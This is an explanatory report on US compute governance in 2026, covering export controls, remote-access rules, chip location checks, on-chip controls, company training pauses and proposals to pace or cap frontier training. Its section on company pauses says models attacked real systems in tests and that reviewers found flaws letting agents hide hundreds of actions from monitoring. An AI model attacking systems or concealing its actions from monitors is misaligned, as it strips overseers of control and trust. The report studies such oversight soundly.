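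When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks also rested on Trump's own earlier order, but AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the whole proposal as not enacted. Its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, is based on a copy of the rule from March 2025. Ansari says the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable in practice, but a proposed rule is weak evidence of that because nobody has to comply with it.

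### Data-centre law in 2026

While cloud monitoring stalled, American politicians and voters turned their attention to the electricity, water and land that data centres use. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. On 3 December, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. New data centres will need plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026).

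Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* explains that the Act bars a utility from passing the additional cost of serving a data centre on to its other customers. Before building anything, the utility must obtain financial guarantees or a contribution from the data centre's owner or operator, in case the centre closes or leaves early. These rules for local supply apply to sites connected after the law took effect. The federal energy regulator has 90 days to propose matching rules for long-distance transmission.

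A utility will therefore have to learn a good deal about a new site's expected demand and finances. It does not need to ask about AI, because the costs fall on "computational-load customers", which include cryptocurrency mines (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The Act also makes transmission cheaper for customers who accept interruptions. A site that chooses this service might be training AI models, since a developer can pause a training run more easily than a chatbot with millions of users, but it could also be a cryptocurrency mine. If more data centres build their own power plants, utilities will meter less of their electricity use, and outsiders would depend more on images and on the permits for the generators.

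The bill that comes closest to monitoring AI is H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which Democrats introduced in June. It would cover sites, or connected groups of sites, above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that operators would have to describe their full environmental impact every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would publish everything except confidential commercial information. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The new bill has a better chance of passing once Democrats control the House in January, but it would still need the Senate's approval and probably Trump's signature.

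If such a report included electricity use, it could be used to estimate roughly the most compute a site could have performed. Our 81-day example run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours, so a site that reported 440 gigawatt-hours for the year could have done at most about four and a half runs of that size with the same chips and efficiency. But a site that trained nothing and served customers all year could report the same figure. The report would also arrive late, since the operator could finish four such runs between one annual report and the next, and the EPA could fine an operator only when a report was six months overdue.

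The European Union goes further on energy, requiring reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for only a few hundred H100s. Operators must disclose their power use, data traffic and waste heat, among other things, but the list that Heim and colleagues quote doesn't include the number of AI chips or the names of the customers using them.

Those two facts would make an environmental report much more useful to an AI regulator, and operators of large sites generally know both. But Congress would have to decide who should receive them, because the EPA has little reason to study training runs, and the center that does study frontier models has no power to demand information.

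## Tracking and controlling chips

An annual report on a data centre's electricity use doesn't show how many chips the centre has. A government could count them by tracking each chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. The United States already has legal powers over most of that route. It created them mainly to keep advanced chips away from China.

### From factory to data centre

TSMC makes Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan. American law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, and it continues to apply after another company builds the chips into a server. That server may pass through a distributor to a cloud company, which installs it and rents it to customers who may be in another country.

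| Stage | What the US government can do | How chips or computing power escape |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Make the factory check who designed the chip | The designer hides its parent company |
| Export | Require a licence for certain buyers and places | The named buyer is a front |
| Resale | Require a licence to send the chip on | Shell companies ship it unmarked |
| Installation | Inspect the site or check the chip's location | The owner shows inspectors a fake |
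| Remote rental | Require a licence to serve certain customers | The customer hides its owners or uses many data centres |

Some of these escape routes appear in an American indictment from March 2026. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), prosecutors allege that an intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth about $510 million allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes, through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, within a few weeks in spring 2025. The indictment also alleges that the group used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

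If an H100 and its share of the server cost $40,000, then $510 million would buy about 13,000 chips. The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China in 2024 and 2025 is 300,000 H100-equivalents, so even a very large prosecution covers a small part of the suspected trade.

### What needs an export licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence. It considers how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who will own or use it. The main measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is

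989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The score is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip is twice as fast.

The bureau first restricted AI chips in October 2022, using a test based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. A year later it replaced that part with performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains.

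In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement, with exemptions for 18 allies and a cap on exports to many other countries. Individual buyers could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, though it kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration took another eighteen months to issue a replacement.

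Meanwhile the administration relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau now judges applications for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The H200 qualifies, with about the same score as the H100, but Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and does not.

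The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of those to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The approvals are therefore little evidence of what China received, though they are good evidence of what Washington was willing to allow. ChinaTalk estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the full number of approved chips would have increased it by nearly a third if each equalled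 an H100.

### Closing the rental gap

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In 2023 the bureau barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether the rule covered renting out the chips' computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. By early 2026, a Chinese company might be allowed to buy H200s for use in Shanghai but would probably be refused them for its own data centre in Malaysia. It could apparently rent faster chips from someone else's data centre there.

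The bureau released an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or one of about twenty other restricted countries. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The limit equals

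12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure of about 750.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, though they could repeat GPT-3's training run in about 12 days. The rule therefore makes it hard to train a frontier model in one foreign data centre while still allowing smaller workloads. A company could try to rent 700 chips from each of 20 data centres, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in three weeks if it could combine them efficiently. Data centres that share a workload count as one under the rule, but an operator might not know that the company was also using the other 19.

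The rule covers chips that companies sold long ago, unlike most technical controls. A data centre that already provides this much computing power to Chinese companies has until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The restriction also applies if a data centre trains a model itself and supplies it to a Chinese company. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

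The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules. The bureau also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Yet it now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a strong argument in court, at least about its past conduct.

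The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country would require data centres to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use. This would give Malaysian authorities the chip counts that are missing from American environmental reports.

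### Megaspeed and the defence bill

On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply restricted goods to the foreign organisations on this list. The best known of the seven is Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the non-profit C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

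The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed more than a year after the United States began investigating the company. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A shortage of investigators does not explain the delay well, since agents were already on the case. The department could have listed Megaspeed earlier without waiting for a criminal conviction.

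The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills.

- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would have to report credible signs of diversion.
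- The **AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips to China and restrict remote access to them.
- The **MATCH Act** would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and let Washington impose its own controls if they did not.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three measures in the defence bill. They are likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. However, Congress had not yet voted on the final text as of 4 December, and last year Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure at this stage. Eastland describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as a permanent one.

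### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act depends on a method for locating a chip from a distance. Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data centre and is easy to fake, so most proposals estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to respond to a message.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
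3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. The number is new each time, so an old recording will not pass.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, or 100 km out and back. The limit is therefore

distance in km ≤ 100 × delay in milliseconds.

If a reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, unless the message travelled faster than light does in fibre. The chip may be much closer, because indirect cable routes, busy networks and the time needed to sign the number all lengthen the delay. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond.

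Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore. Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 km away, so a signal from a server in Singapore would need at least 20 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return over fibre, or 13 over the fastest possible link. A reply in 5 milliseconds rules out Hainan, though the chip could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A reply in 40 milliseconds proves almost nothing, because the network may be slow. With servers in several cities, an inspector can combine the maximum distances from each one to narrow down the chip's location.

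A smuggler could put a relay in Singapore to pass messages to chips in China, but the relay cannot sign anything itself, so the round trip would take too long. Extracting a chip's secret key and copying it to a device in Singapore would work, but would require a laboratory attack on each chip. The easiest evasion is to disconnect the chip. Authorities would therefore need a rule for silence. If a million chips were abroad and 1 per cent were offline for ordinary reasons, inspectors would have 10,000 chips to ask about, or 1,250 eight-chip servers.

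Ansari considers software-based location checks feasible in the near term. He cites an estimate that several dozen servers could be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That figure covers the measuring network but not the staff who would investigate chips that failed the check or did not respond.

### What Nvidia has introduced

Nvidia describes its system, Fleet Intelligence, as a service for monitoring chips, built around a small program that customers install on their servers. The service reports the chips' condition and inventory, and can confirm cryptographically that they are genuine. In December 2025, a company official said Nvidia could also use communication delays to estimate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The service became generally available in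 May 2026.

Using Nvidia's monitoring software was entirely voluntary at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. In November Nvidia began requiring it of Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

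Nvidia has leverage over customers who want more chips, but it has not said when its tracking requirement begins, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, as Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes. When the requirement covered only Southeast Asia, customers did not have to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the American government by default, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). The November announcement says customers can use the tool to prove where their chips are during official audits.

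The system also covers a small share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000. Even if each were as powerful as 2.5 H100s, they would amount to about 2 per cent of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The system supports the H100's generation, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that its cryptographic checks work only on the two newer generations. A smuggler who already has chips also has no reason to install its software on them.

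Location checks would do nothing about remote rental, because they don't show who is using a chip. Nvidia has separately told buyers not to rent more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies. Many customers could meet that limit and still break the new American rule, because 760 H100s is a tiny share of a large data centre.

### Mechanisms inside the chip

Other proposals call for chips that report on their work or stop working unless authorized. Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms that most directly concern chips.

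| Mechanism | What exists | Rating | Use on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by delay | Software, and secure hardware in recent chips | Near term | Possible on recent chips if the owner installs it |
| Workload attestation | Secure computing on single chips | Needs research and development | Limited |
| Counting operations | Counters designed for debugging | Needs research and development | Possible, but owners could tamper with the counters |
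| Licences that expire | Designs, and similar commercial features on Intel processors | Needs research and development | Secure versions need new chips |
| Networking limits in the chip | Proposals | Speculative | Need new chips |

Workload attestation would let a chip sign a statement about what it had run, such as a particular safety test, without revealing the model or its data. The H100 has a protected area that could produce such statements. Ansari found that the H100's secure mode did not yet work across many chips at once. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so for now attestation could verify a small test but not the training of a large model.

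A chip with an expiring licence would need a signed permit, valid for a fixed period or amount of computing, and would slow down when the permit ran out. In one design, it would fall to 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, the 100,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days would need about eight years.

A more secure version would spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each able to disable part of its circuitry. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per lock too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even several times that number would be a modest share of the chip, so the locks' size is a smaller problem than proving that they are secure.

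Networking limits would let chips communicate quickly within an approved group but slowly outside it, to stop anyone from joining many groups into a large cluster. One proposal sets the outside limit at 1 gigabyte per second. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so sending them over a single connection at that speed would take 13.5 minutes. That is far too slow for conventional training, in which chips exchange results after every step. But INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was trained on machines across several continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has yet shown that such infrequent synchronisation works for frontier models. If it does, networking limits will lose most of their value before anyone can build them into chips.

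Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and 2035. Chips already sold matter less as the total grows. If the world's computing power increased 2.2-fold a year, chips sold before a given date would make up 45 per cent of it after one year and 9 per cent after three. However, they would still work, and the earlier arithmetic put the world's stock at about 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1 per cent of which could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days.

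### Security, sales and Chinese substitutes

China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this and says its program only reads data and cannot switch chips off. Location checks need little more than a signature, so they add fairly little risk if outsiders can inspect the code. Expiring licences raise much more serious concerns. Anyone who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and an attacker who blocked renewals could slow down thousands of data centres. Governments that import chips would also give Washington, or whoever issued the licences, power over their hospitals and banks.

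The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes it hard to call location checks infeasible, although nobody has yet tested them publicly against determined smugglers.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and he expects similar results for AI chips. This is a fair warning about the long term, but customers can leave only if another supplier has chips to sell. AI chips are scarce, and Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, could lose revenue sooner. It expects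 about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China and would face new limits under the MATCH Act.

Huawei is nevertheless growing quickly. Townhall reports that it shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the same period of 2025. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites an American official's mid-2025 forecast that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year. Either the forecast was far too low or the two figures count different chips. Both figures count units and don't measure computing power, though one Nvidia chip can do the work of several Huawei chips.

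Export controls probably did encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but relaxing them would not necessarily reverse the trend. Washington approved nearly 880,000 chips for export, and by May none had shipped. When the policy changed in December 2025, analysts already doubted that Beijing would let companies buy them. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that very strict controls can speed up the growth of a rival's own industry, while lax ones encourage evasion. That supports enforcing limited controls carefully, though this kind of model cannot determine the right limit.

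Enforcement will need more people whichever controls remain in force. The interim rule alone requires officials to judge licence applications, read monthly reports and work out who owns a data centre's customers. Signed location checks could save much of the time inspectors spend counting servers, and a replica server could not pass them. The checks would help less in a case like Megaspeed, where investigators had to find out who controlled the company and its customers, and senior officials had to decide whether to act.

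### Are the controls aimed only at foreigners?

The federal rules in force in early December 2026 restrict compute for foreign buyers but largely leave domestic developers alone, as critics of American policy sometimes point out. An American company can buy a million chips, install them in Texas and train a model of any size without a federal licence. The only federal requirement to report large training runs ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that imposed it.

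The export rules favour American companies abroad. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if monthly reports list the parties, the product, its TPP and the number of chips. The Commerce Department could therefore know more about the chips an American company sends to Malaysia than about those it installs in Texas. The H200 rule also gives American customers priority.

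The AI Diffusion Rule would have been a partial exception. It controlled the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. American developers would have had to comply only when they sent those weights abroad, and the government never enforced the rule.

Export powers can also directly affect a domestic developer, as they did Anthropic in June, but that action applied to finished models and did not limit the company's chips. The data-centre law that Trump signed in December is compulsory and domestic, but it covers who pays for electricity.

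American chip sellers bear much of the burden of controls aimed at foreigners, since they must apply for licences, question customers and give up sales. The Chip Security Act would add to their duties, but the controls would still be aimed at foreigners because the act covers only chips sent abroad. Congress could require the same technology at home, since a chip that can respond to a signed challenge in Malaysia can also respond to one in Texas.

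## Limiting the pace of training

Chip controls affect who can buy computing power, but they don't restrict what developers train with the computing power they already have. Many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies now want to limit how fast developers build more capable models. Proposals range from leaving the decision to each company to banning any training run that uses more than a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

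### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted parts of their training in 2026, mostly after their models attacked real systems during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described its first pauses on 18 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed on 31 August. In the table, an environment is a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, with software that scores the model's attempts.

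| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Until some time in August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
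| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |

OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the restart date for its largest training run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company on the autumn pause.

The two-week and 11-day pauses added up to 25 days, or 7 per cent of the year, and did not stop all of OpenAI's training. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down for longer. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, and it estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model use being monitored.

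Outsiders could check very little of this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure for the length of the August pause. On 23 October, OpenAI confirmed in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had resumed training 22 days earlier. An electric utility would probably not have noticed either pause if the chips had been switched to other work.

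METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, had inside access to OpenAI during a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

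Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, points out that OpenAI's safety rules have also allowed it since 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. The reason, according to 80,000 Hours, is that a company that holds back even for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

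### From private pauses to a common pace

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes the letter's main request, which was for the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were requesting the means to slow development, and a government could grant that request without imposing a slowdown.

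In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on 12 September for a slowdown and proposed three steps towards it. He argued that AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors, and he also cited the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

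1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with other countries, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could not make a company pause, but they would make a future pause much easier to confirm because they could see which jobs were running.

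The second step may be illegal without government help. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation.

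Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but does not trust the competing companies to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit could indeed protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. This is a good reason for a public authority to set the limit, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

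### Dividing up a company's compute

A company can slow its research without switching off any chips, by using more of them to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a way for others to check that it has done so.

1. **Log.** The company records every job, how many chip-hours it used and who ran it. For research jobs, it also records the code and data, as well as any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
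2. **Classify.** It converts the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work, which helps make models more capable, and everything else. Safety research that also improves capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company estimates idle time separately.
3. **Disclose.** It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
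4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Their example compares a company's compute before and after a slowdown.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards, other research and idle chips | 15% | 29% |

The 66 per cent appears to include 2 percentage points of customer use that the company later trains on. Compute for capabilities research falls by a factor of 3.3, while customers get 2.7 times as much.

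OpenAI could still carry out very large training runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in 42 days using 20 per cent of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, compared with 13 days using 66 per cent. But the 42-day run would leave no compute for other capabilities research, including the experiments that improve OpenAI's methods.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as the company buys chips. If its total compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, its capabilities research regains its old amount of compute after

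t = ln(old share / new share) / ln *g*.

If compute grows fourfold a year, the cut would set research compute back by ln 3.3 / ln 4 years, or about 10 months. Research compute would then keep growing as fast as before. Amodei hoped for a delay of a year or two. Slower progress in methods would add to the 10 months, but a longer delay would probably need a deeper cut or a share that falls over time.

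Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is enough against a company determined to misreport. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then, but nobody has tested this design at a frontier developer. If the error is 6 per cent of all compute, a company that disclosed 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26 per cent, almost a third more.

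The random sample would catch large-scale misclassification more reliably than small amounts. If a fraction *f* of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work is really capabilities work, the chance that 30 projects drawn in proportion to compute include at least one such project is

1 − (1 − f)^30.

That is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. The auditor would also have to recognise the project from its description.

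Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The maximum fine under that law is $1 million. At $3 per H100-hour, a fleet the size of OpenAI's uses that much compute in about 11 minutes. Dean and Larsen want to move the figures into financial filings or a stricter regulation as soon as possible, because executives would then face real liability for a false statement.

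AI Futures Project would have the government set the shares. In its example, a developer must use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for capabilities. A cut from 66 per cent to 5 per cent would delay research compute by about 22 months, again assuming fourfold growth. The group expects safety research to advance capabilities about as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, which reduces the delay to about 16 months.

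An inspector would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies publish the results of their safety research and most of its code. A company could still use compute meant for safety research to improve its models, but its competitors could copy the improvements. However, researchers may avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work. The group recommends starting with a requirement of about 5 per cent and raising it once the rules work.

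As an alternative to limiting compute, the group also suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow development most if AI systems do speed up their own improvement, and hardly at all if they don't, so sceptics of rapid self-improvement would have less reason to object.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour moving compute from risky research to other uses, but only after automated AI research passes a danger threshold set in advance. They are not sure the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would still start developing ways to verify pacing now, because the form they prefer would be impossible without preparation.

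Measuring progress is also difficult. AI Futures Project would adjust the required shares of compute based on how quickly models improve, using something like Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Deciding when to tighten or relax a rule on shares of compute requires such a measurement, though the rule itself does not.

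### Caps on training runs

A cap limits the size of a training run, regardless of how much compute the developer has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could stop all runs above a set size. One of its eight authors belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier training.

Their plan combines limits built into chips, a global register of chips and their users, and controls on how many chips companies may make and export. They compare it to a tax system, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold some of it before anyone can avoid paying, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, chips could block a forbidden training run before it starts, while inspectors would search for runs that got past the block.

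To keep the cap up to date as methods improve, the proposal calls for giving models a broad set of tests and revising the cap when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. By its own account, some of the mechanisms, particularly those inside chips, are not ready to use.

A limit inside each chip is difficult to apply to a training run, because the run uses many chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 80 chip-years, and no single chip would come near that total. The limit would have to apply to the total operations of a whole cluster, or stop chips from joining large clusters without permission.

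Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, proposed a stricter international agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require the registration of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The cap would have allowed GPT-3, but training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the permitted compute, and Grok 4 about 500 times.

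Sixteen H100s, which fit in one of the racks Meta used to train Llama, would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster of that size poses little threat to the cap. Twenty such clusters could reach that total in three months if their owners could combine them efficiently over ordinary internet connections. The registration limit is therefore low enough to make cheating slow and awkward, but it would also apply to many universities and ordinary businesses with no interest in frontier AI.

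### What inspectors would have to verify

Under any such agreement, each country would declare its large computing sites and what they were doing. Inspectors would then need to establish three things:

- that each declared model and its outputs came from the computation the country described;
- that the models had the properties the rules required, such as a particular result in a safety test;
- that no large sites were missing from the declarations.

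According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much compute a country has and how the country allocates it. Checking what a particular run produced is much harder. Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are also the least developed. He recommends equipment that shows signs of tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors use, because a government with enough time and money could probably defeat any physical lock.

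Sites that inspectors miss become a bigger problem as the cap gets lower. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s, drawing about 1.4 megawatts, could perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days but would take eight years to reach 10^26. Inspectors who could reliably find every site of 5 megawatts or more might be able to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a smaller site would need more than two years to reach it. They would have little hope of enforcing a cap of 10^24 with power readings alone, and would also need accurate records of chip sales and probably informants.

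Verification is easier within one country. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with full access to the companies would be enough to verify compliance with American rules, because a company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own data centres, while a national government might well do so.

### Washington and Beijing

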